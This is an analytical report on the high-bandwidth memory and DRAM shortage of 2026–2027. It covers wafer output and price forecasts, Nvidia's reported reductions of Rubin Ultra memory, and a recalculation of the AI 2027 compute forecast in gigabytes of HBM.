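Samsung was probably at the lower end of its range in September 2026, when it was processing about 150,000 HBM wafers a month, half of them for HBM4. It had earlier aimed for 170,000 to 200,000 by the end of 2025, according to SemiMedia. TrendForce's early forecasts were also too high. Amid industry worries about oversupply, it expected HBM to reach 10 percent of DRAM bits in 2025 (TelecomLead, *HBM to double DRAM share by 2025 amid oversupply concerns*), but the later figure is 8 percent. The forecasts for 2027 could also be too high.

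Higher yields can partly offset a shortage of wafers. Samsung's HBM4 yield reportedly rose from about 60 percent to nearly 80 percent in six months. If those figures cover both dies and stacking, each wafer now produces about 1,300 gigabytes of HBM, a third more than before.

### Output in 2026 and 2027

HBM's share of DRAM bits rose from 8 to 9 percent while total DRAM shipments grew by nearly a fifth, which implies that HBM output grew by about a third in 2026. In August, TrendForce projected that HBM bit shipments would grow by 50 to 60 percent in 2027 and still fall short of demand. The table applies these growth rates to the 2025 estimates. Its last column shows how many 288-gigabyte chips the working figure would supply if no packages failed and all the HBM went to such chips.

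| Year | Low (exabytes) | Working figure (exabytes) | High (exabytes) | 288 GB chips (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 2026 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 14 |
| 2027 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 21 |

TrendForce's August projection for HBM in 2027 looks more cautious than its June forecast. In June, it expected HBM to rise from 9 to 13 percent of DRAM bits, which would mean 44 percent growth in HBM even if total DRAM output stayed flat. The 50 to 60 percent HBM growth it projected in August would fit that rise in share only if total DRAM output grew by just 4 to 11 percent, and TrendForce expects strong growth in total output.

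### DRAM prices through the shortage

Memory makers negotiate contract prices for ordinary DRAM with their large customers, usually every quarter, and HBM prices once a year. Smaller buyers pay spot prices, which change daily.

In early 2025 there was no sign of a general shortage. Contract prices were falling, and the DRAM industry's revenue dropped 5.5 percent to $27 billion in the first quarter, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. Prices began to rise in the second half of the year. In October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the low end of its forecast for fourth-quarter contract price increases from 8 to 18 percent, because cloud companies were ordering more memory for their servers.

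| Quarter | TrendForce's forecast rise, ordinary DRAM | Rise according to press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 18–23% | |
| Q2 2026 | | about 80% |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | about 40% |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | about 20% |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% | |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% | |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | |

The last column comes from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), which cites reports that TrendForce collected. Its figures differ most from TrendForce's own forecasts in the third quarter of 2026, for which DRAMeXchange had expected a rise of 13 to 18 percent. Revenue rose 24.5 percent that quarter, which, with Counterpoint's figure of 4 percent growth in shipments, implies that the average price rose about 20 percent. Ordinary DRAM may have risen somewhat more, because the average includes HBM, which is sold on annual contracts that hold the average down. Still, a 40 percent rise seems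 too high for the market as a whole.

The industry's revenue reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, seven times its level in early 2025, and almost all of the increase came from higher prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* compares a 369 percent rise in revenue over a year with a 4 percent rise in shipments over a single quarter. Even if shipments had grown 4 percent in every quarter of that year, they would have risen only 17 percent.

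The latest figures, from Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), confirm TrendForce's forecast that prices will rise 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2026, or 15 to 20 percent with HBM included. Prices are rising more slowly than before. Long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half the memory that customers buy, and PC and phone makers can't absorb much larger increases. Spot prices have started to fall. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33 on November 27, 0.7 percent less than at the previous count, according to 권's *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (2026).

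Supply has stayed tight even as price growth has slowed. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. This probably describes the supply left for customers outside the large cloud companies. It can hardly refer to total output, since TrendForce expects shipments to grow.

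### Are ordinary DRAM lines a reserve for HBM?

Nearly four-fifths of DRAM wafers still went to products other than HBM in 2026. Makers can shift some of this capacity to HBM, because much of the factory equipment can make either product. But the circuit designs differ, so makers have to choose before a wafer enters the factory, and they cannot turn a finished DDR5 wafer into HBM.

HBM also requires extra manufacturing steps. The factory etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper. It then grinds down the back of the wafer to expose the copper, bonds the dies into stacks, and tests them before and after bonding. Each step needs its own machines and clean-room space, and engineers who know how to run them. In 2024 Micron's HBM capacity was about half of what the industry had expected, which Asia Business Daily attributes mainly to inexperience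 with the vertical copper connections.

Even switching between ordinary products has been slow. In late 2026, customers wanted more low-capacity server modules, and makers tried to supply them but couldn't meet demand. TrendForce attributed the shortfall to limited parts, limited packaging and testing capacity, and inflexible wafer lines (蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*).

DRAMeXchange's forecast already includes a large shift to HBM, from 22 percent of wafers at the end of 2026 to 30 percent a year later. If total capacity stayed at 1.8 million wafers a month, 144,000 wafers a month would move to HBM, about a tenth of ordinary DRAM capacity. Over a full year, these wafers would yield about 1.7 exabytes of HBM instead of nearly 6 exabytes of DDR5. A scenario that uses the 2027 figure for HBM therefore already counts these converted lines, and can add more only if it assumes an even larger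 shift.

Whether the makers will go that far depends on how much they earn per wafer. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E cost more than four times as much per bit as DDR5, according to I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*. HBM3E takes three times the wafer area per bit, so a wafer of it brought in at least a third more revenue than a wafer of DDR5. Then DDR5 prices rose every quarter while annual contracts kept HBM prices nearly fixed. DRAMeXchange calculates that by the first quarter of 2026, a wafer used for 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM and was more profitable.

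The difference has since become large. Counterpoint's average of $1.90 per gigabit is about $15 a gigabyte, slightly more than the $14 expected for HBM4. At the earlier estimates of gigabytes per wafer, ordinary DRAM would earn about $51,000 a wafer and HBM4 about $14,000. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) also finds that HBM sells for nearly the same price as ordinary DRAM, although it costs about three times as much to make.

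TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That works out to $24 to $44 per gigabyte, or $24,000 to $44,000 per wafer. HBM4 would earn about as much per wafer as ordinary DRAM at late-2026 prices only if it sold at the top of that range and had a yield like the nearly 80 percent reported for Samsung.

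These are rough averages, and besides revenue, the makers have to consider their commitments to Nvidia and other large customers, who may also buy server memory from them. But DRAMeXchange expects the makers to divide their wafers according to the HBM prices they can get. Chip designers may therefore have to pay several times as much for HBM just to secure the output in the 2027 forecast.

### How long the shortage may last

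Most forecasters expect DRAM to stay scarce through much or all of 2027. Several new factories open that year, but DRAMeXchange expected in July that they wouldn't begin meaningful production until the second half of 2027 or add much output before 2028. HBM and the SOCAMM modules in Nvidia's servers are also taking more wafers, which leaves fewer for ordinary server memory, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026). The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell is more optimistic. It expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and the market possibly to shrink in 2029, according to *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* (Chiang, 2026).

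The main disagreement is about 2028. Samsung expects the shortage to last through that year because new factories and equipment take so long to install. SK Hynix has effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, counting volumes still under negotiation. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects the imbalance to continue beyond 2027 in key segments, partly because memory makers are putting profit ahead of volume. In an article on HBM4E die size, backlist gives the longest forecast, a bottleneck through 2030.

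TrendForce now expects ordinary DRAM prices to level off in late 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. In its pessimistic scenario, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027 and drop further in 2028. Morales (2026), in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, contrasts TrendForce's outlook with the memory makers' own statements.

*メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), a Japanese report by すまほん!! on two TrendForce releases from late November, gives reasons why the surge in memory prices may end in the second half of 2027 or later. New factories and denser processes will keep increasing supply through 2028, while TrendForce expects server shipments to grow more slowly that year. Some Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders for 2027. Server makers could also reduce their stocks if Nvidia gives less financial support to smaller AI cloud companies or if American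 export rules tighten. The November midterm elections may affect how quickly companies can build data centers.

So far, the lost orders haven't eased the shortage, because North American cloud companies immediately bought the memory that the Chinese companies gave up. Samsung executive Kim Yong-kwan also plays down the risk from smaller AI clouds, which make up about 8 percent of the market. But some of the demand may be stockpiling. DRAMeXchange reports that American cloud companies accumulated DRAM in the second quarter of 2026 because they didn't have enough CPUs to finish their servers, and that they kept buying because they expected a shortage in 2027.

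These companies' budgets are also limited. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that the large cloud companies' capital spending would rise 50 percent in 2027, and that memory's share of it would rise from 47 to 68 percent. For every $100 they spent in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027, including $102 on memory. Spending on everything else, including buildings, power equipment and accelerators' logic dies, would fall from $53 to $48. Companies are unlikely to spend twice as much on memory and less on everything they need it for, so either prices will rise more slowly than TrendForce assumed or the companies will buy less memory.

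Neither side's forecasts deserve much confidence. The makers benefit when customers fear a long shortage and sign long-term agreements, and TrendForce has revised its forecasts several times. In May, its *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) raised the forecast for the 2027 memory market from $843 billion to $1.28 trillion. The November forecast, which TrendForce presented as a reduction, was $1.57 trillion.

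A fall in DRAM prices wouldn't necessarily create a glut of HBM. TrendForce's scenarios for 2028 are mainly about ordinary DRAM, and SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements. But cheaper DDR5 would make HBM the more profitable use of a wafer again, giving memory makers a reason to convert more production lines to HBM. HBM output could therefore grow faster in a weak memory market than during the shortage.

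## How the shortage changes the memory put on each chip

From the H100 in March 2022 to the B300 in March 2025, HBM per Nvidia chip grew by about 53 percent a year. At that rate, a chip released in the second half of 2027 would have about 840 gigabytes. Nvidia once planned even more for that date, with 1 terabyte on Rubin Ultra. But in August 2026 The Information reported that Nvidia was testing versions with much less memory, partly because it might not get enough HBM for the original design. The smallest version would have less memory than the Rubin chips now in production. Memory per chip therefore depends partly on supply, so a scenario can't simply extend the past growth rate.

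### The plans for Rubin Ultra

Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra in 2025 as a much larger package than Rubin. Wccftech lists four large logic dies and an FP4 speed of 100 petaflops, compared with two dies and 50 petaflops for Rubin. With 1 terabyte of HBM4E, the package would have had about 1.8 times as much memory per petaflop as Rubin.

*Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* (Tom's Hardware) says that Rubin Ultra's 1 terabyte of memory was to come from 16 stacks. Each stack would need to hold 64 gigabytes, or sixteen 32-gigabit dies. But TrendForce says that Nvidia's baseline design from 2025 through the first half of 2026 used 12-Hi HBM4E, which has only 12 dies per stack. With the same dies, 16 of those stacks would hold 768 gigabytes. Nvidia was still showing a tray with four logic dies and 1 terabyte at its GTC conference in 2026, so its engineers may already have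 been planning for less memory than it advertised. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) describes the announced figure as "up to" 1 terabyte, which would cover both configurations.

On August 4, 2026, TrendForce reported that Nvidia had begun to consider three alternatives to 12-Hi HBM4E: 8-Hi HBM4E, 12-Hi HBM4 and 8-Hi HBM4. TrendForce's explanation was that memory makers would have too few wafers for HBM in 2027, and that nobody knew when 12-Hi HBM4E would pass Nvidia's tests or how quickly its yield would improve. A few days later, three people with direct knowledge of the trials told The Information that Nvidia had tested at least three versions. Tom's Hardware's summary of that article mentions capacities of 192 and 256 gigabytes, fewer than 16 stacks, and HBM4 in place of HBM4E.

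TrendForce reports stack heights, while The Information reports capacities. To convert between them, the table assumes 24-gigabit dies for HBM4, as in Rubin, and 32-gigabit dies for HBM4E, as in SK Hynix's samples.

| Stack type | GB per stack | With 8 stacks (GB) | With 16 stacks (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-Hi HBM4E | 64 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 12-Hi HBM4E | 48 | 384 | 768 |
| 12-Hi HBM4 | 36 | 288 | 576 |
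| 8-Hi HBM4E | 32 | 256 | 512 |
| 8-Hi HBM4 | 24 | 192 | 384 |

Eight 8-Hi stacks would provide either capacity that The Information reported, 192 gigabytes with HBM4 or 256 gigabytes with HBM4E. Sixteen stacks of any of these types would provide more than 256 gigabytes, so Nvidia was probably testing a package about the size of Rubin's, with eight stacks and two logic dies.

If so, part of the fall from 1,024 to 192 gigabytes comes from the smaller package. It has half as many stacks, each stack has half as many layers, and each memory die holds three-quarters as much. Memory per package falls by 81 percent, but memory per logic die falls by 63 percent, from 256 gigabytes to 96. A given amount of computing power would require about twice as many of the smaller packages, so comparing memory per package exaggerates the cut. Still, 192 gigabytes is a third less than Rubin has with the same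 number of stacks. At Rubin's FP8 speed, that would be 22 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, compared with Rubin's 33.

Many articles reported the change, but they had few original sources. The articles by 권 and Tom's Hardware, and *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* by Li (2026), all appeared in the days after The Information's article, and the first two cite it. Tom's Hardware notes that SemiAnalysis had earlier suggested a possible reduction. TrendForce's account came out before The Information's and matches it on the stack heights and the possible return to HBM4, so the tests probably took place. Neither account established which version Nvidia would choose.

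Nvidia hasn't confirmed any of this. When SemiAnalysis reported in July that Kyber, the rack designed for Rubin Ultra, had slipped from 2027 to 2028, Nvidia replied only that "our roadmap is intact". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, didn't address the delay either (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). If SemiAnalysis is right, Rubin may remain Nvidia's main new chip through 2027, and the typical capacity would stay at 288 gigabytes for longer.

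*Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026), apparently the latest report, said in September that Nvidia was moving Rubin Ultra from 12-Hi to 8-Hi stacks. As of early December, Nvidia doesn't seem to have published the chip's final memory capacity. The most likely values are 192 and 256 gigabytes, but 288 and 384 remain possible if HBM supply improves.

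### Why Nvidia might choose shorter stacks

Suppose memory makers can supply 96 million good DRAM dies. That is enough for 8 million 12-Hi stacks, which would supply 1 million chips with eight stacks each. The same dies would make 12 million 8-Hi stacks, enough for 1.5 million chips with eight stacks each. Total memory is the same in both cases, 288 million gigabytes if each die holds 3 gigabytes.

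The real gain is slightly larger, because shorter stacks are less likely to fail during bonding. The same dies equip 1.56 times as many chips if each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, and 1.69 times as many if each succeeds 97 percent of the time.

Removing layers doesn't reduce bandwidth, since the number of data connections depends on the number of stacks. An 8-Hi chip has two-thirds of the memory of a 12-Hi chip but the same bandwidth. The 1.5 million chips therefore have 50 percent more total bandwidth and arithmetic speed. This fits TrendForce's account of Nvidia's priorities for Rubin Ultra, in which faster data connections come first and higher shipments second.

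The choice between HBM4 and HBM4E matters more for speed. TrendForce expects each connection to carry 14 to 16 gigabits a second with HBM4E, but only 11 to 12 with an improved HBM4. At those rates, a chip with eight stacks and HBM4's 2,048 connections per stack would reach 29 to 33 terabytes a second with HBM4E and 23 to 25 with the improved HBM4, both faster than Rubin's 19.2. A 192-gigabyte chip with the improved HBM4 could read its whole memory in about 8 milliseconds, compared with 15 for Rubin.

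Shorter stacks also make each chip cheaper. At the $24 to $44 per gigabyte that TrendForce's forecast implies for HBM4 in 2027, removing 96 gigabytes saves $2,300 to $4,200. But the extra half-million chips need their own logic dies, base dies, packaging, servers and electricity. At Rubin's lower power setting of 1,800 watts, 1.5 million chips draw 2.7 gigawatts, while a million draw 1.8 gigawatts. A buyer short of electricity may prefer fewer chips with taller stacks.

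Nvidia can get extra logic dies more easily than extra HBM, because AI chips use a much smaller share of the world's advanced logic wafers than of its HBM. The number of chips that a given HBM supply allows depends on how much memory each package carries. The roughly 6.2 exabytes estimated for 2027 would be enough for 6 million packages with 1,024 gigabytes each, 21 million with 288 or 32 million with 192. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that Nvidia would remain the largest HBM customer in 2027, based partly on 1 terabyte per Rubin Ultra. At 192 gigabytes per package, Nvidia could ship over five times as many packages with the same total memory, if it could get the other parts.

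### More chips for each model

How much a smaller memory per chip affects users depends on how many chips share a model. Nvidia uses models with 1, 2 and 10 trillion parameters as examples for its Rubin racks. In Nvidia's FP4 format, the weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model take about 1,110 gigabytes, so they fit on four chips with 288 gigabytes each but need six chips with 192 gigabytes each.

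The KV caches take additional memory. Nvidia doesn't give their size for these models, so the next table uses the earlier figure of 42.9 gigabytes for a 128K-token conversation with a 70-billion-parameter Llama-type model. Larger models often need more per token, though newer designs can need much less. The table shows how many chips are needed to hold the weights and the caches for 100 such conversations. It leaves out working space and assumes the model can be divided evenly among any number of chips.

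| Model | Weights and caches (GB) | Chips at 192 GB | Chips at 288 GB | Chips at 432 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 4,850 | 26 | 17 | 12 |
| 2 trillion parameters | 5,410 | 29 | 19 | 13 |
| 10 trillion parameters | 9,850 | 52 | 35 | 23 |

Cutting the memory on each chip from 288 to 192 gigabytes lets the same supply of DRAM equip about 50% more chips, so the total number of conversations the industry can hold in HBM doesn't change much.

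An operator with a fixed number of chips loses more. Eight 288-gigabyte chips can hold the 2-trillion-parameter model and 27 conversations, but eight 192-gigabyte chips can hold the model and only 9, because the weights take the same space. In a rack of 72 chips, the weights take up a small part of the total memory, and the number of conversations falls by 35 percent, from about 457 to 296. Having less memory on each chip therefore gives large racks an advantage over eight-chip servers.

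Li writes that buyers may have to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models. Dividing a model among more chips increases the traffic between them, and Nvidia has also lowered the speed of the NVLink connections that join Rubin chips in a rack, from the originally planned 3.6 terabytes a second per chip to 3.

### Rubin's bandwidth and the eight-chip server

Nvidia announced Rubin's 288 gigabytes in 2025, before memory became scarce, so that capacity doesn't show an effect of the shortage. Rubin's bandwidth, however, changed several times. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* gives targets of 13 terabytes a second in March 2025, 20.5 in September 2025 and 22 in January 2026, with about 20 then expected for early shipments. Nvidia's product page now lists 19.2, 13 percent below the January target.

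ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) converts this to the speed of each data connection, which fell from about 10.75 to 9.375 gigabits a second. That is still faster than the 8 the HBM4 standard requires, but the makers couldn't supply enough memory that met Nvidia's higher target. Nvidia told Wccftech in October that the earlier numbers were "preliminary architectural targets" and that the new ones reflect what the system sustains in volume production.

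A lower bandwidth requirement probably increases the number of usable stacks, because some that would fail at the higher speed can pass at the lower one. It doesn't change the number of gigabytes on a chip or the wafers needed to make that memory. Windows Report cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that SK Hynix supplies about 70 percent of the HBM4 for Rubin's 72-chip racks and Samsung the other 30 percent. With only two suppliers, Nvidia can't reject many of their stacks and still get enough memory.

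The lower bandwidth affects users who need fast answers. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) calculates that a system limited by memory bandwidth would reach about 87 percent of the speed its owner planned for. An operator could make up the difference with about 15 percent more chips, which would need 15 percent more HBM. Nvidia replies that the published third-party tests of Rubin already used chips with 19.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth.

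Nvidia reduced capacity as well as bandwidth in the eight-chip Rubin server. Total HBM fell from 2.3 to 2 terabytes, and bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 terabytes a second. The lower capacity replaces the 288 gigabytes per chip in Nvidia's June data sheet for the server. One Nvidia page still lists the older figures, marked as preliminary, but ServerNews and PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* give the lower ones as final. The 72-chip rack still has 20.7 terabytes of HBM.

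Nexithon Technologies infers that each chip in the smaller server has seven working stacks instead of eight. Seven 36-gigabyte stacks would give each chip 252 gigabytes and the eight-chip server 2,016 gigabytes, which matches the new total. At the speed of the stacks in the rack, the server's 56 stacks would deliver 134 terabytes a second, slightly more than Nvidia lists. Counting only usable memory, as Nvidia did for the B300, would lower the total only to about 2.2 terabytes, so it can't explain the whole change.

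If Nvidia leaves out a stack, a million of these chips need 36 million gigabytes less HBM. But it may instead be selling packages in which one stack or its connections failed. Memory makers would then still have produced eight stacks for each chip, and the HBM requirement would remain 288 gigabytes per chip. The server's FP8 speed also fell, from 140 to 130 petaflops, so these could be lower-grade chips in general. Nvidia has not said which explanation is right.

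Rubin arrived roughly when Nvidia had said it would. Nvidia's 2025 plan was for the second half of 2026, and NVIDIA (2026) announced on May 31 that production was increasing toward full volume. In November, the first racks were still only reaching the large cloud companies, according to Nexithon Technologies. So B300s probably make up much of Nvidia's 2026 shipments. This raises the memory needed for a given amount of FP8 computing power, but not for a given number of chips.

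### AMD and the cloud companies

AMD has instead chosen to put more memory on each chip. Nexithon Technologies lists the MI455X with 432 gigabytes of HBM4 and 23.3 terabytes a second of bandwidth, which is 50 percent more memory and 21 percent more bandwidth than Rubin. AMD's 72-chip Helios rack has about 31 terabytes in total. In the example with the 2-trillion-parameter model, 13 MI455Xs would provide enough memory, compared with 19 Rubins or 29 chips with 192 gigabytes each.

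AMD may be able to plan for so much memory per chip partly because it buys less HBM overall. Epoch AI's estimates leave about 15 percent of the 2025 HBM market for AMD and Google together, compared with 69 percent for Nvidia. A million MI455Xs would need 432 million gigabytes, about 7 percent of the working figure for 2027. Nvidia makes so many chips that adding 144 gigabytes to each would require a large share of the world's HBM. AMD's figures are for a planned product, though, and the shortage could still affect how many it ships.

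TrendForce reports that several cloud companies are considering less HBM for the next generation of chips they design themselves, but doesn't name the companies or give capacities. If they replaced 12-Hi stacks with 8-Hi stacks of the same dies, their chips would also lose a third of their memory. Nvidia's reductions would then be part of a wider change, with AMD as the main exception.

### What software can save

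Operators can also reduce the memory they need by storing each number in fewer bits. Changing the KV cache from 16 to 8 bits halves its size. The 2-trillion-parameter model with 100 conversations would then need about 17 chips with 192 gigabytes each. With a 16-bit cache it needed 19 chips with 288 gigabytes each, so the smaller cache would more than make up for the four layers missing from each stack.

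This only works if the model stays accurate enough, and it can't be repeated many times. Going from 16 to 4 bits removes three-quarters of the data, so any compression after that could save at most the remaining quarter. The weights in the example are already in FP4, so most further savings would have to come from the caches.

Operators can also move idle caches out of HBM. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, found that on average 97 percent of the input tokens in an AI agent's request repeat its previous request, according to Nexithon Technologies. In a 128K-token input, only about 4,000 tokens would be new. Operators therefore have a strong reason to keep caches between requests, which means storing more of them for longer.

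In most of the Rubin configurations that Artificial Analysis tested, the caches went to the CPU's memory, which is also in short supply.

Better use of memory can still raise output a great deal. Artificial Analysis found that Rubin racks processed up to about 5.7 times as many tokens per megawatt as B300 racks, with the largest gains at high speeds for each user. Both racks have the same amount of HBM. Much of the improvement must come from Rubin's faster memory and arithmetic, so it doesn't measure the effect of software alone, but it does show that output can grow without more gigabytes per chip. (Nvidia advertises a 30-fold improvement in performance per watt, under different test conditions.)

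These savings may not reduce the amount of HBM that companies buy. Nvidia estimates that agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as earlier AI applications. In its example of a commercial service, the free tier runs a 235-billion-parameter model with 32K tokens in the cache, while the two most expensive tiers run a 2-trillion-parameter model with 400K. At the Llama-type model's rate, a 400K-token cache takes 131 gigabytes at 16 bits and 66 at 8 bits. An operator who went from 16 bits to 8 but also from 128K tokens to 400K would therefore need more memory than before.

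These projections come from Nvidia, which benefits from high demand. The current shortage is a stronger reason to expect buyers to use up the memory savings. According to Nexithon Technologies, SK Hynix says its HBM orders are more than twice what it can supply. Some of those orders may be precautionary, but if the figure is roughly right, SK Hynix would still sell all its HBM if every customer halved its requirement. For the next year or two, memory savings from software are therefore more likely to make buyers accept chips with 192 or 256 gigabytes, which would let Nvidia build more of them, than to leave any HBM unsold.

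## Published compute scenarios recalculated in memory

The ratios worked out so far can be used to estimate the memory requirement of projections that don't state one. This section recalculates three projections, chosen because each uses a different unit. The compute forecast behind *AI 2027* counts H100-equivalents, a January 2026 calculation uses gigawatts, and OpenAI's October 2025 plan with Samsung and SK Hynix is already in wafers.

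### AI 2027 and its 100 million H100-equivalents

In Dean's forecast, published in April 2025, the world's stock of AI computing power grows from 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The industry produces 11 million in 2025, 25 million in 2026 and 60 million in 2027. Memory makers have to supply memory for all 96 million, which is slightly more than the growth in the stock because chips in the forecast last only about four years.

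In the forecast, this growth comes from both more chips and better chips. Each year, factories make about 1.65 times as much AI chip area as the year before, and each unit of area is about 1.35 times as fast. Yearly production, measured in pieces the size of an H100's logic die, rises from 5.5 million in 2024 to 25 million in 2027. The speed of the average piece rises from 0.9 to 2.4 times that of an H100. The 96 million H100-equivalents therefore need only about 50 million H100-sized pieces of silicon.

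Dean names HBM and advanced packaging as bottlenecks to making more chips. HBM production lines had reportedly expanded 2.5-fold in 2024, but SK Hynix was projecting demand growth of only 1.6-fold a year. Dean still expected the makers to double their output each year, then divided by 1.2 because taller stacks are harder to make. The result was 1.65-fold growth a year, or 4.5-fold from 2024 to 2027. This is close to the working estimates of HBM output, which rise 4.1-fold, from 1.5 exabytes in 2024 to 6.2 in 2027.

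But chip area grows at the same 1.65-fold rate, so HBM per unit of chip area cannot increase. An H100 has 80 gigabytes for its one logic die, while the B300 and Rubin have 144 gigabytes for each of their two.

Converting the forecast to gigabytes requires a chip mix. The calculation below assumes Nvidia chips at their rack speeds. For 2025, the mix is a quarter H200s, half B200s and a quarter B300s. For 2026, it is three B300s for every Rubin, because Chiam, Xie and Wang expected Blackwell chips to outsell Rubins that year (*The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, 2026). For 2027, it is three Rubins for every B300. At BF16, these mixes give 95 gigabytes per H100-equivalent in 2025, 99 in 2026 and 79 in 2027. At FP8, they give 95, 70 and 40.

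| HBM in exabytes | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required at 80 GB per H100-equivalent | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Required by the chip mix at BF16 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Required by the chip mix at FP8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Required if each H100-equivalent were a 288 GB chip | 3.2 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 27.6 |
| HBM output, working estimate | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 13.2 |
| HBM output, low estimate | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 8.2 |

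Only the 288-gigabyte reading exceeds the working estimate of output. It is twice that estimate and also exceeds the high estimate of 15.7 exabytes. This reading mistakenly counts each H100-equivalent as one current chip. With the mixes above, the 96 million H100-equivalents are about 30 million chips at BF16 and fewer than 20 million at FP8.

Taking memory from phones and PCs wouldn't cover the shortfall at 288 gigabytes per accelerator either. Chiam and colleagues calculate that halving consumer device shipments in 2026 would free 55,390 million gigabits of memory, or 6.9 exabytes. At a trade ratio between three and four, the same wafers would yield 1.7 to 2.3 exabytes of HBM, while the shortfall is more than 14 exabytes.

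The other three readings fit less easily within the low estimate. The BF16 mix would use all 8.2 exabytes, and packaging losses of 5 percent would push it over. The fit is worse year by year than in total. In 2027, only the FP8 mix fits within the low estimate for that year. The BF16 mix and the 80-gigabyte rule both need about a quarter more HBM than that estimate, and unused supply from 2025 can't make up the difference because buyers have already put that memory into chips.

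The evidence on output is mixed. Chiam and colleagues also write that a 25 percent cut in consumer shipments would free 27,690 million gigabits, nearly 80 percent of 2026 HBM demand. That implies total HBM demand of about 4.3 exabytes, close to the working figure of 4.0 for output. *DRAM Deficit*, in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, cites a TrendForce forecast that HBM demand would grow about 70 percent in 2026, which would put 2025 at about 2.5 exabytes instead of 3.0.

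Epoch AI's estimate of the total memory bandwidth of AI accelerators shipped since 2022 implies that they hold only 1.7 to 2.5 exabytes of memory. In the working figures, memory makers produced 4.5 exabytes in 2024 and 2025 alone. Unsold chips, unfinished packages and the Chinese stockpile explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, so the working figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

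With the same chip mix, the 6.2 exabytes of HBM estimated for 2027 would be enough for 79 million H100-equivalents at BF16 or 156 million at FP8, compared with the 60 million in the forecast. The low estimate of 3.8 exabytes would be enough for 48 million at BF16 or 96 million at FP8.

The memory this forecast requires depends on the precision used to compare chips. Dean defines H100-equivalents by total processing performance, which favors short formats. Read strictly, that definition would count the B300 at its FP4 speed, and the total requirement would fall to about 4.6 exabytes. But Dean projected the speed of future chips at FP16, with 1 petaflop for the H100, 2.5 for the B200 and 6 for Rubin. Rubin turned out to do 4 petaflops at BF16, so the industry would have to build more Rubins than the forecast implies to reach the same total. The BF16 row follows Dean's arithmetic, and the FP8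 row is closer to the definition.

The forecast's later section on running AI research agents lists chips with much more memory than those Nvidia now sells, including an Nvidia chip with 768 gigabytes in 2027 and another with 1 terabyte in 2027 or 2028. If the 768-gigabyte chip had the 6 petaflops projected for Rubin, it would have 128 gigabytes per H100-equivalent. Sixty million H100-equivalents of such chips would need 7.7 exabytes in 2027, more than the working estimate for that year. So the forecast's production figures fit the likely HBM supply, but they wouldn't if most of the chips had as much memory as its roadmap assumed.

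Dean also imagines the leading AI company designing its own large inference chip, with the computing power of 100 H100s and 17.8 terabytes of HBM. By the end of 2027, the company uses the equivalent of 10,000 of these chips for automated research. They would need 0.18 exabytes of HBM, about 3 percent of that year's working estimate, so HBM supply wouldn't prevent this. A footnote describes each chip's memory as 360 stacks of 24 gigabytes, which would total only 8.6 terabytes. Stacks of 48 gigabytes would total 17.3 terabytes, close to the stated figure, so the 24 is probably an error. The discrepancy affects the forecast's count of AI researchers. Each chip can run 440 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model with 17.8 terabytes, but the same formula gives about 70 with 8.6 terabytes, because the weights take up 5 terabytes either way.

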